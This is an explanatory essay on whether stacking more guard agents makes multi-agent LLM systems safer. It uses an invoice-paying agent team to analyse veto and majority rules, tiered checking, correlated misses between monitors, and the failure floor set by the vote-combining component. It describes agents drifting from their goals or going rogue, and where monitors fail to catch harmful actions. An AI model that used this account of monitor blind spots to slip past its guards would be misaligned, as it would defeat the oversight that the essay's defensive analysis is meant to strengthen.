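# Whether adding more guard agents makes multi-agent AI systems safer

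## What guard agents are, and the argument for having more of them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves, exchange messages and use tools. Each agent is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that reads and writes text, running in a loop with its own instructions. It can take a few kinds of action, such as querying a database or sending an email. A guard agent, or guard, is a component outside those working agents that checks their messages or actions and can flag them, block them or escalate them to someone else. A company can put one guard around its agents, or ten, but it isn't obvious that the tenth makes the system safer.

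A company might hand its supplier invoices to a team of three agents. A reader extracts the supplier, amount and bank account from each invoice. A matcher compares these with the purchase order and the delivery note. A payer sends the money through the bank's software. This is now an ordinary use of agents. *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026), a guide to Microsoft's November conference, lists processing expenses among the things agents already do in businesses, and calls such agents a new kind of insider.

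The team can do damage by paying a supplier that does not exist, paying the right supplier into the wrong account, or paying the same bill twice. A guard is meant to stop this, but it can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful action that the guard lets through, and a *false alarm* is a harmless action that it flags or blocks, such as paying a genuine bill from a supplier that has just changed banks.

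### What counts as a guard

A guard's only output is a judgment of what the other agents do. The matcher also looks for errors, but it isn't a guard, because comparing an invoice with an order is a step in paying it. The payer would have nothing to work from without the matcher, whereas removing a guard would let the work continue with less checking.

Guards also differ from safety training, in which a developer adjusts a model so that it tends to avoid harmful behaviour. Training changes the payer itself, while a guard stands between the payer and the bank. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that the controls over what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. He traced the idea to a 1970s principle of computer security that a program must not be able to get around or alter whatever enforces its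 limits. Safety training cannot satisfy that principle, however good it gets, because it relies on the model to restrain itself.

People can also do the checking. Someone in the accounts department can ring the supplier and answer for the decision afterwards, but people are slow and there are never enough of them. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that went from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes, where a comparable one a year earlier took about fourteen days. People can't keep up with attacks that spread this fast, so guards usually check everything and escalate a little of it to a person, although an escalated case does not always reach a person first. Microsoft's Triage Agent can, by Microsoft's count, reach a verdict on about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue of its Defender security software, and analysts then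 review its reasoning.

Guards can work with or without a language model. An *LLM judge* reads text and gives a verdict. For example, it might read the emails behind a change of bank account and decide whether the change looks genuine. A *rule layer* applies fixed rules, such as "Hold any payment above €10,000 to an account less than thirty days old", and always gives the same answer for the same input.

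### Where a guard can sit

*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing and monitoring multi-agent systems, describes such a system as three sets: the agents, the directed channels along which one agent can send messages to another, and the external tools and resources the agents can reach. A guard can be placed at any of these or over the whole system.

A guard on a single agent reads that agent's inputs and outputs. If it were on the agent that reads invoices, it could catch an account number that doesn't appear on the invoice, but it wouldn't see what the paying agent later did with a correct one.

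Some faults arise only in what agents pass to each other, so a guard has to read their messages to catch them. One risk that Wang and colleagues list is goal drift, in which a task changes a little each time an agent passes it on. For example, "pay this supplier's invoices where they match an order" might become "pay this supplier's invoices" two agents later. A guard that watched only the paying agent would miss the change, because that agent would be following the instructions it received.

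A guard on actions sits at the tool, in this case the bank's software, and checks each payment just before the money leaves, which is the last point at which a guard can stop it. A rule layer works well for this guard because a payment order has fixed fields, which rules handle well. But the order contains little context, so a well-formed order to pay a fraudulent bill looks much like one to pay a real bill.

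Finally, a guard can read the record of what all the agents did. Suppose the agents pay a bill on Monday, then pay it again on Thursday from a second copy that came in by email. Each payment looks fine alone, so only a guard that reads both will notice the duplicate. Such a guard is often slow because it has to wait for a pattern, and some of the money may be gone by the time it recognises one.

A guard's timing therefore matters as well as its position. The software in *TrinityGuard* can intercept messages in transit. It can also log every message, tool call and change in an agent's state as a stream of events for monitors to read while the system runs. An interceptor can hold back a payment, whereas a monitor that only reads the stream can raise an alert, perhaps quickly, but something else has to act on it.

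### Guards that companies can already install

The number of guards is a practical matter because guards now come in sets. Wang and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sort the hazards of multi-agent systems into twenty types and assign each type its own monitor agent. Eight types concern a single agent, such as fabricating information or misusing a tool. Six arise in communication, such as goal drift. The other six belong to the system as a whole, such as a cascading failure, where one agent's error brings down the agents that depend on it. The monitors run in parallel and write alerts to a common store. A central mechanism then judges the alerts, applying a separate policy to each risk.

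A company that installs the full set gets twenty guards in an afternoon. Each monitor looks for a different kind of problem, so the company doesn't get twenty checks on each payment. A fault in the central judging mechanism could also affect all twenty monitors.

Microsoft announced a set of its own on 19 October 2026. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented it as a way for organizations to contain the risk from their agents and adapt protection continuously. According to *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026), each agent has a risk score based on signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organization intended, and the agent is allowed to do less as it rises. *Microsoft unveils tools to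 monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) summarised the possible responses as blocking the agent from making changes, requiring human intervention, and shutting it down.

If the payer on the invoice team begins sending money to unfamiliar accounts, for example, the system might first remove the payer's power to change anything but still let it read the ledger. If the score keeps climbing, the system can hold the agent's higher-impact actions until a person approves them, and at the top of the scale it isolates or stops the agent. The monitoring runs outside the agent's container, so a compromised agent cannot switch it off.

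Microsoft added a team of what it calls Guardian Agents on top of this system. According to Riley, they start investigating when an agent's risk score changes. They can recommend containment or apply it themselves, while people keep control of the policy and the approval rules. They are guards in the full sense because they are AI agents that watch other AI agents and can stop them. But they might never investigate a harmful payment that didn't change the score, and adding five more Guardian Agents that rely on the same score would not help.

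Perception, the security suite that includes the Guardian Agents, only left preview in November 2026. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) listed four defensive ("blue team") agents and one Recon Agent as generally available, while the risk score had just reached preview. There are already many agents to watch, though. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) reported that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents on the Agent 365 platform since May. This is the vendor's own count, and it doesn't show how many of those agents do anything consequential or work in teams. But even if only a small fraction do, many companies would have to decide how many guard agents to buy.

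### What "safer" means

Here, "safer" means that the whole system, guards included, causes fewer harmful outcomes at a stated level of useful work. The company with the invoices cares about how much harm the system does while still paying the bills, whereas a seller of guards will naturally quote the share of harmful actions that a guard catches in a test.

A guard can get much better at its own check while barely reducing the whole system's failures. Suppose the team would make 100 bad payments a month with no guard, 20 to invented suppliers and 80 duplicates. A guard that checks only whether suppliers exist catches 90% of the payments to invented suppliers. If its maker improves that to 99%, the guard's misses fall tenfold, from 2 a month to 0.2, but the company's bad payments fall only from 82 to 80.2.

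The condition about useful work is needed because a guard that blocks every payment would otherwise count as perfectly safe, even though the company would soon have no suppliers. A fair comparison therefore holds useful work fixed. For example, the team must pay 95% of genuine bills on time both with and without the extra guard, and the safer arrangement is the one that lets through less harm. False alarms also matter in this comparison. If a guard wrongly holds 2% of 9,900 genuine payments in a month, somebody has to release 198 payments, which is more than all the bad ones combined.

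Judging actions is also different from judging outcomes. If the bank recalls a mistaken transfer within the hour, the team has taken a harmful action but little harm has followed. The duplicate bill leads to a loss even though each of the two payments looks correct.

*TrinityGuard*'s safety score partly measures the safety of the whole system, since it covers channels and complete runs as well as single agents. The score is the share of test cases in which a judge model detects no violation, which makes it useful for finding weak spots. But it would also rise if the judge missed violations, and it does not measure how much work the system completes.

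### The case for more guards

There is a simple, good argument for adding guards. Suppose each guard misses 10% of the harmful actions it checks, and an objection from any one guard is enough to stop an action. Out of 1,000 harmful payments, one guard lets 100 through. A second guard misses 10% of those, which leaves 10, and a third leaves 1. The share that gets past every guard, called the *joint miss* rate, falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. In general, if each guard misses a share *m* of the harmful actions that earlier guards missed, *n* guards together miss a share *mⁿ*.

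For the invoice team, with its 100 attempted bad payments a month, that reduces losses from ten a month to about one a year.

By this argument, the guards don't need to be excellent. Ten guards that each miss half of all harmful actions would jointly miss about one in a thousand, the same as three guards that each miss a tenth. Improving a single guard's miss rate from 10% to 0.1% would mean eliminating 99 of every 100 misses, and those are presumably the hard cases, since the guard didn't catch them. Adding two more guards of the same quality looks far easier. Accounts departments have long followed the same logic, with one person entering a bill, another approving it, and a third signing for the payment.

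The case for adding guards does not rest entirely on the arithmetic. If any guard can veto an action, and the guards do not affect one another's verdicts, then a new guard cannot let through a payment that the existing ones would have stopped. It might catch very little, but it cannot increase the number of joint misses, so on this argument there is no reason not to add it.

Nadella, whose company sells guards, accepts part of this. The essay recommends that models test and verify one another. It then warns that a company can end up with one opaque model inside an opaque layer of software, watched by another opaque model: "nested black boxes". Nadella offers no measurements, and the remedies in the essay, which include using different models and validating each model independently, resemble a list of things that Microsoft would like to sell. The worry is still a fair one. The multiplication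 treats each guard as a clean filter with a known miss rate, and it works only if a good deal else is true. It needs six premises, and the sections that follow take them in this order:

1. **The verdicts combine well.** Several guards will sometimes disagree about a payment, and some rule has to turn their verdicts into one decision. The figures above assume that a single objection stops the payment, whereas under a majority vote two guards can overrule the one that was right.
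2. **The misses are independent.** One guard's miss must make another guard's miss no more likely. If a second guard lets through half of what the first one missed, instead of a tenth, the pair misses 5% of harmful payments and not 1%.
3. **The guards do not share the agents' weaknesses.** A guard that runs on the same model as the payer, or trusts the same false document, may accept a bad payment for the reason that led the payer to make it.
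4. **Some guard can see each harm.** A guard cannot catch 90% of duplicate bills if it only ever reads one bill at a time. For that kind of harm its miss rate is 100%, and multiplying by 100% changes nothing.
5. **The costs are bearable.** Every guard takes time and computation, and every false alarm holds up a genuine bill. If the company can afford the extra guard only by paying fewer suppliers on time, the comparison at equal work may go against it.
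6. **The guards add no new failures.** A guard is one more piece of software with access to the company's payments, and often with the authority to stop them. The fallback argument holds only if its arrival leaves everything else working as before, including the people who may check less carefully because they know that it is there.

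## How several verdicts become one decision

The argument that each new guard divides the misses by ten depends on a single objection being enough to stop an action. That is only one possible *combination rule*, or way to turn verdicts into a decision. Two companies with identical guards can have very different systems if they choose different rules.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Each guard misses 10% of the harmful actions and falsely flags 1% of the harmless ones, and its misses and false alarms are independent of the other guards'. Real guards are rarely independent, but how their verdicts are combined matters even when they are.

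A single guard catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged actions is harmful, because harmful actions are so rare.

### Counting the verdicts

Under *any-guard veto*, an action goes ahead only if every guard approves it. If each guard has a miss rate of *m*, the miss rate for *n* guards together is *mⁿ*, as before. A single flag is enough to block a harmless action, so if each guard has a false-alarm rate of *f*, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

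Five guards with a veto miss 0.1⁵ of the harmful actions, or 0.001%, so one would get through about every 27 years. Their combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, so they hold up about 4,900 harmless actions every day. If the guards' errors weren't independent, the combined rate would be different, but the problem would remain. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), that rate always lies between the highest false-alarm rate of any single guard and the sum of all the guards' rates.

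With a *majority vote* of three guards, two flags stop an action. The group misses a harmful action if at least two guards miss it, which happens with probability 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³, or 2.8%. Replacing *m* with *f* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, about 30 a day. Both rates are lower than a single guard's. With a veto, the same three guards would miss only 0.1% of harmful actions. The vote therefore lets through 28 times as many harmful actions as the veto, but raises about 2,940 fewer false alarms a day.

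Both rules are cases of *k-of-n approval*, under which an action goes ahead once *k* of the *n* guards approve it. A veto sets *k* equal to *n*, and a majority vote of five guards sets it to 3. The general formulas, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* guards out of *n*, are:

- misses: the sum of C(*n*, *j*) · *m*ʲ · (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from *k* to *n*
- false alarms: the sum of C(*n*, *j*) · *f*ʲ · (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

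| Guards | Approvals needed | Miss rate | One harmful action gets through every | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 of 1 | 10% | day | 1,000 |
| Three | 2 of 3 (majority) | 2.8% | 3.6 days | 30 |
| Three | 3 of 3 (veto) | 0.1% | 100 days | 2,970 |
| Five | 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.86% | 12 days | 1 |
| Five | 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 217 days | 98 |
| Five | 5 of 5 (veto) | 0.001% | 27 years | 4,900 |

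With five guards, each additional approval required reduces misses and increases false alarms. Moving from four approvals to five would prevent fewer than two harmful actions a year and add about 4,800 false alarms a day. That might be worthwhile for a bank transfer of ten million euros, but it makes no sense for office supplies. Zanolini (2026) describes the general pattern in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*. Requiring every layer to approve an action makes a system as safe as its guards allow, but it also blocks more legitimate actions than any other approval rule.

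### Averaging scores

Many guards produce a suspicion score, say from 0 to 1, before they give a verdict. A system can average these scores and stop any action whose average exceeds a threshold. Averaging keeps information that a vote discards. If three guards each score a payment 0.45 and flag only scores above 0.5, all three would approve it, but a system that averages their scores with a threshold of 0.4 would stop it.

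Averaging can also hide a correct warning. If one guard recognises a fraud and gives it 0.95 while the other two give it 0.1, the average is 0.38 and the payment goes out, whereas a veto would have stopped it. Averaging also requires that a given score mean the same thing from every guard, and there's no reason to expect that of guards from different makers.

### Tiers

In a tiered system, only some actions reach the second guard. *StepShield* (2026) describes one in which fixed rules settle 74.2% of agents' steps and an LLM judge reads the rest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected the great majority of negatives and left the heavier computation for ambiguous cases.

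A common way to define "ambiguous" is to set a margin around the threshold and escalate every score inside it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) explains that a wider margin reduces misses but uses more compute, because it sends more cases to the compute-intensive stage. In its tests, though, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed accuracy on four of the five datasets.

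The choice of which verdicts to escalate to a second guard matters more than the width of the margin. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two policies. Under *confirmation*, the second guard reviews only the actions the first one flagged, and the system stops an action only if both flag it. Under *screening*, the second guard reviews only the actions the first one approved, and either guard can stop an action.

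Confirmation adds little work because the second guard reads only the actions the first one flagged, about 1,009 a day in the 100,000-action example. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two stages err independently, their catch rates multiply and so do their false-alarm rates. The pair would then catch 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the harmful actions and falsely flag 0.01% of the harmless ones. False alarms would drop from 1,000 a day to 10, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be for harmful actions.

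But the misses go up from 1 a day to 1.9. Adding a guard has almost doubled the harm that gets through, even though the guards' errors are uncorrelated, nobody is attacking the system and nothing has malfunctioned. The argument that a new guard can't let through anything the old ones would have stopped holds when every guard has a veto, but it fails when the new guard can overrule an old one.

Screening gives the same results as a veto, 0.1 misses and 1,990 false alarms a day, and saves very little work because the second guard has to read the 98,991 actions that the first one approved. It saves more when the first guard flags a lot. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* reports a test in which screening sent 58.1% of requests to the second stage. The catch rate rose from 88.0% to 92.3% and the false-alarm rate from 2.6% to 4.3%.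 Running the second check on every request would have required only 1.7 times as many second-stage checks. According to the same paper, an earlier implementation had combined the computation needed for confirmation with the catch rate of screening, but no real system could have both.

### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

Five guards with a veto look ten thousand times as safe as one guard, but they also flag five times as many harmless actions. If a single guard that scores actions were allowed more false alarms, it could also catch more harm by lowering its threshold. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that a threshold only selects a point on the guard's trade-off curve. Testing whether extra guards improve the curve itself requires comparing them with the single guard at the same false-alarm rate.

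If five independent guards may together flag only 1% of harmless actions, each may flag only 1 − 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.2%. Each guard must then flag less readily than it would alone, so it misses more harmful actions. How many more depends on the guard. If its scores for harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width, a guard that misses 10% at a 1% false-alarm rate misses about 23% at 0.2%. Five such guards, any of which can block an action, together miss about 0.07% of harmful actions, or one every five months, compared with one in 27 years without the adjustment. A single guard with a 1% false-alarm rate misses about 150 times as many, so under ideal conditions adding guards still helps when the overall false-alarm rate is held at 1%.

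Measured guards have done much worse than that. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors on 344 harmful requests that the underlying model was willing to answer. These monitors check user requests to a single model rather than the actions of a team of agents, but the rules for combining their verdicts are the same. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the best one missed 153 of the harmful ones. The best pair, in which either monitor could flag a request, missed 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. When the best monitor alone was allowed to flag 1.8%, it missed 116.

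Karne then held every pair to a total false-alarm rate of 1%. Under an either-flags rule, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor, which missed 153. The closest pair missed 163. Averaging did better for one pair, which missed 133, but it hurt every pair that included the weakest monitor. All seven monitors together missed 184. Overlapping misses explain only part of the loss. If the closest pair's misses had been independent, it would have missed 149, hardly better than the best single monitor. Most of the loss came from splitting the false-alarm allowance between a strong monitor and a weaker one.

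Extra verdicts can still help when the limit on wrongly rejected solutions stays the same. Nie and colleagues had language models check solutions to mathematics problems and allowed them to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. On a set of competition problems, a single yes-or-no verdict from one model could meet that limit only by accepting everything, so it filtered out no invalid solutions. Asking the same model many times and using the share of rejections as a score gave the researchers a threshold they could adjust, which let them filter out 38.4% of invalid solutions. The benefit levelled off as votes accumulated. A different design, in which one component proposed specific errors and another checked whether each error was real and serious, filtered out 70.4% with the same underlying model.

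### When weak voters outvote the best one

The usual justification for voting is a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with each larger odd group size and approaches 1.

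The table above applies the theorem to guards that each judge 90% of harmful actions correctly. A majority of three judges 97.2% correctly, and a majority of five judges 99.1% correctly.

A majority vote reduces misses only if the guards are right more than half the time *on harmful actions*. If they aren't, more votes make things worse. High overall accuracy isn't enough, since a guard that approved everything would be right on about 99,990 of the 100,000 daily actions and still miss every harmful one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) illustrates the decline with a model that repeatedly judged whether coding agents had met particular requirements. On the one-fifth of requirements it usually got wrong, a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of five 4.4%, and a majority of nine never. The last result was guaranteed, because the same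 nine verdicts determined which requirements counted as "usually wrong", but it does show that voting makes a judge wrong more often where it is already usually wrong.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models whether AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected raised that to 30.9%, still less than a third, and also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human-labelled examples to find that four was the right threshold.

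Voters also have to be about equally good. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* gives the example of five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong voter alone, because the three weak voters, though better than chance, can outvote the two strong ones. Giving each strong voter three times the weight of a weak one raises the group's accuracy to 92.7%.

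Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give a condition under which adding two voters is sure to help: their combined weight must exceed that of any existing member. The ideal weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a guard that catches 90% of harmful actions has a weight of 2.20. Adding two guards that catch 80%, with a combined weight of 2.77, raises the catch rate to 92.8% under majority vote. Adding two that catch 70%, with a combined weight of only 1.69, lowers it to 86.8%. If any one guard could veto an action, adding that same weaker pair would instead cut the misses from 10% to 0.9%.

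A panel should therefore be compared with its best member, because comparisons with the average member overstate its benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge short passages in three collections, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The panel scored slightly higher than its best judge on one collection (72.0% against 71.8%) but lower on the other two (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten three-judge panels that five strong judges can form, and the best panel beat the best judge by 0.06 percentage points.

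However, a panel's vote helps protect a company against choosing the wrong judge. To rely on a single judge, the company has to know which one is best, and Kohli's best judge on the first collection was a different model from the best judge on the second.

### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, measured how much that insurance helps when the redundant agents are workers rather than guards. They used a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical substance. One agent finds the substance's page at the European Chemicals Agency, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns a code for each hazard. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each did the third agent's job. A separate component, the *voter*, kept each code that a majority of the models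 reported. An answer counted as correct only if all its codes matched the agency's record.

Each model processed nine substances ten times, always from the same saved pages. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote masked 36 of these 37 individual failures and failed in 1 of 70 runs, which was no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

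The researchers also estimated a range for each failure rate, assuming that four in five substances would have several hazard statements. For the vote they used the formula

θ_system = θ_voter + (1 − θ_voter) × Φ

where θ_voter is the probability that the voter itself fails and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail together. However small Φ becomes, the system cannot fail less often than its voter. They did not measure the voter's failure rate but tried several values:

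| Configuration | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, voter fails on 0.1% of demands | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, voter fails on 5% | 8.3–10.8% |
| Vote, voter fails on 10% | 13.1–15.5% |

Three models and a vote are roughly as reliable as the middle model alone if the voter fails on 5% of demands, and less reliable if it fails on 10%.

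These estimates are tentative. The researchers picked the nine substances by hand, and ten runs on one substance provide much less information than one run on each of ten substances. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three. When the researchers counted each substance once, the ranges became too wide to distinguish the vote from the best model. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, but with so few difficult substances, there was a 4 in 7 chance of that anyway.

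### The combining component as a single point of failure

The floor in the formula also applies to guards, because every set of guards needs something that collects the verdicts and acts on them. Suppose five guards each have a veto, and the component that collects their objections drops one harmful action in a thousand. The guards miss 0.001% of harmful actions, but the whole system misses 0.101%, so one gets through about every 100 days instead of every 27 years. Doubling the guards to ten would change almost nothing, since nearly all the remaining misses come from the collector.

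This component can easily go wrong when a verdict is missing. In the experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, the vote failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer, which the formula had not allowed for. The two remaining models then had to agree, so when one of them left out a code, the vote dropped it.

Something similar can happen when one of three guards in a majority vote goes offline. If it still takes two flags to stop an action, both remaining guards have to object, and the miss rate rises from 2.8% to 19%, almost twice that of a single guard. If it still takes two approvals to let an action through, the miss rate falls to 1%, but false alarms rise from 30 a day to 1,990. A company should decide which rule it wants before an outage. The two are easy to confuse because they give the same result when all three guards are running.

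Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to assess feedback written by models, and the judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time. The majority rule needed eight votes for "valid", so every missing verdict counted against the feedback. This distorted the estimates of how often each model's feedback was right. The largest error was 14.8 percentage points, and it fell to 4.8 after the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts. Estimates from the rule that counted objections barely changed. That stability is useful for measuring quality, but in a guard system, a rule that counts only objections treats a crashed guard as one that approves.

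A few lines of fixed code can count votes very reliably. The floor on the system's miss rate becomes a serious problem when a language model reads the guards' reports and decides what to do about them. If that model wrongly dismisses 10% of the well-founded alerts it receives, the system misses at least 10% of harmful actions however many guards it has, which is no better than the single guard it started with.

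## Independence: how often guards miss the same thing

Multiplying the guards' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only when their misses are independent. Two guards that each miss one fraudulent bill in ten will together let through one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same bills. Testing each guard separately would give the same results in both cases.

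What separates the two cases is the correlation between the guards' misses, written φ (phi). It is 0 when the misses are independent, 1 when the guards miss exactly the same actions, and negative when each guard tends to catch what the other misses. For two guards with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives this formula from the definition of correlation. For each guard, a harmful action scores 1 if the guard misses it and 0 if the guard catches it. The average of a guard's scores is its miss rate, and the average product of the two guards' scores is the joint miss rate. Subtracting *p*₁*p*₂ from the joint miss rate gives the covariance, and dividing that by the product of the two standard deviations gives φ, which can be rearranged into the formula.

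Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two LLM judges that each missed 59 of 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. Multiplying the rates predicts that both would miss 1.1%, about 6 actions. Both actually missed 29, or 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43:

0.011 + 0.43 × 0.094 = 0.052

Adding the second judge still cut the misses from 59 to 29 when either judge could veto. If the judges' misses had been independent, it would have cut them to 6. Correlation can reduce the benefit of another guard to zero, but if every guard has a veto, adding one can't increase the number of misses.

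Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. They fail together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the second checker errs only when the first does too. A company that knows only each guard's error rate could misjudge how often both fail by a factor of ten.

### What a correlated set is worth

Engineers who build redundant safety equipment use the *beta factor*, which Yang describes as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause makes the other channels fail too. A *common cause* is one fault that makes several guards fail together, such as a false document that they all read. In Yang's pair, each judge shared 29 of its 59 misses with the other. About 6 of those would have coincided by chance, so the beta factor is a little under one half. It measures the share of one guard's misses that a backup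 won't catch, but it doesn't give the *effective number of guards*, which is the number of independent guards that would perform as well as the correlated set.

Kish's *effective sample size*, which comes from survey statistics, does give such a number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

Here *n* is the number of guards and φ is the average correlation over all pairs. If each guard's error has variance σ², the average of *n* errors has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)φ)/*n*. The formula gives the number of independent guards whose average error would have the same variance. With φ at 0.43, two judges count as 1.4, three as 1.6 and ten as 2.05. Adding more judges never raises this number above 1/φ, which is 2.3.

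That ceiling applies to averages and, roughly, to votes. For a veto the important quantity is how often every guard misses, and Yang's measure, *multiplication-equivalent layers*, is built on it. It is the number of independent guards that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the guards' own miss rates. For the two judges it is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054, or 1.32.

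The score can be too high when two guards have very different miss rates. Suppose one guard misses 10% of harmful actions and the other misses 50%, including everything the first misses. The second guard adds nothing, yet the pair scores 1.54, because the weaker guard raises *g*. Yang therefore reports each score beside its floor, the score the same guards would get if their misses overlapped as much as possible.

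With three or more guards, the correlations between every pair do not determine how often all of them miss the same action. Suppose three guards each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful actions, and every pair shares 50 misses. If every pair shares the same 50, all 50 actions get through, and the third guard catches nothing the other two both miss. The shared misses could also be different for each pair, with the remaining guard catching them, and then nothing gets through. Every pair has a correlation of 0.44 in both cases.

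In practice, pairwise correlations seem to underestimate how often all models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction.

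### Programs written 27 times

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that separate authors would make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with the idea, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

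The classic test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

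Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with as many as eight failing on the same input. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a group of three on 0.004%, about a seventeenth as many. If versions with that average failure rate had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about 0.00015%, a nearly 500-fold improvement. The actual improvement was far smaller, but it still contradicts the claim, sometimes drawn from this experiment, that redundancy doesn't work.

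Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed the shared faults. The reply cited a later experiment led by NASA, in which 20 versions were developed with a process close to the one the critics recommended. The NASA-led researchers also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Groups of three versions reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

The joint failures often came from different mistakes in unrelated parts of the programs, triggered by the same input. In questionnaires, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem they had found hardest.

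Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment could establish that separately developed versions of extremely reliable software fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to count. AI guards fail much more often, so their joint failures are easier to study.

### Hard cases are enough

Guards can fail together even when they don't share a model, a designer or a document. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985, using a mathematical model that Yang draws on, that failures can coincide just because some cases are harder than others.

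Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a guard of a certain kind misses harmful action *x*. If two such guards err independently on any given action, they both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Their joint miss rate over all actions is then the average of θ², which equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of θ. If every action is equally hard to catch, the variance is zero, and multiplying the guards' average miss rates gives the correct joint rate. Otherwise, multiplying them underestimates how often both guards miss the same action.

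Suppose one fraudulent bill in ten is hard to spot, and a guard misses 70% of the hard ones and 4% of the others, or 10.6% overall. If two such guards check every bill, 49% of the hard ones and 0.16% of the others get past both, or 5.0% overall. Multiplying the two guards' overall miss rates would predict only 1.1%. These figures are close to those for Yang's two judges, even though the only link between the guards in this example is the difficulty of the bills.

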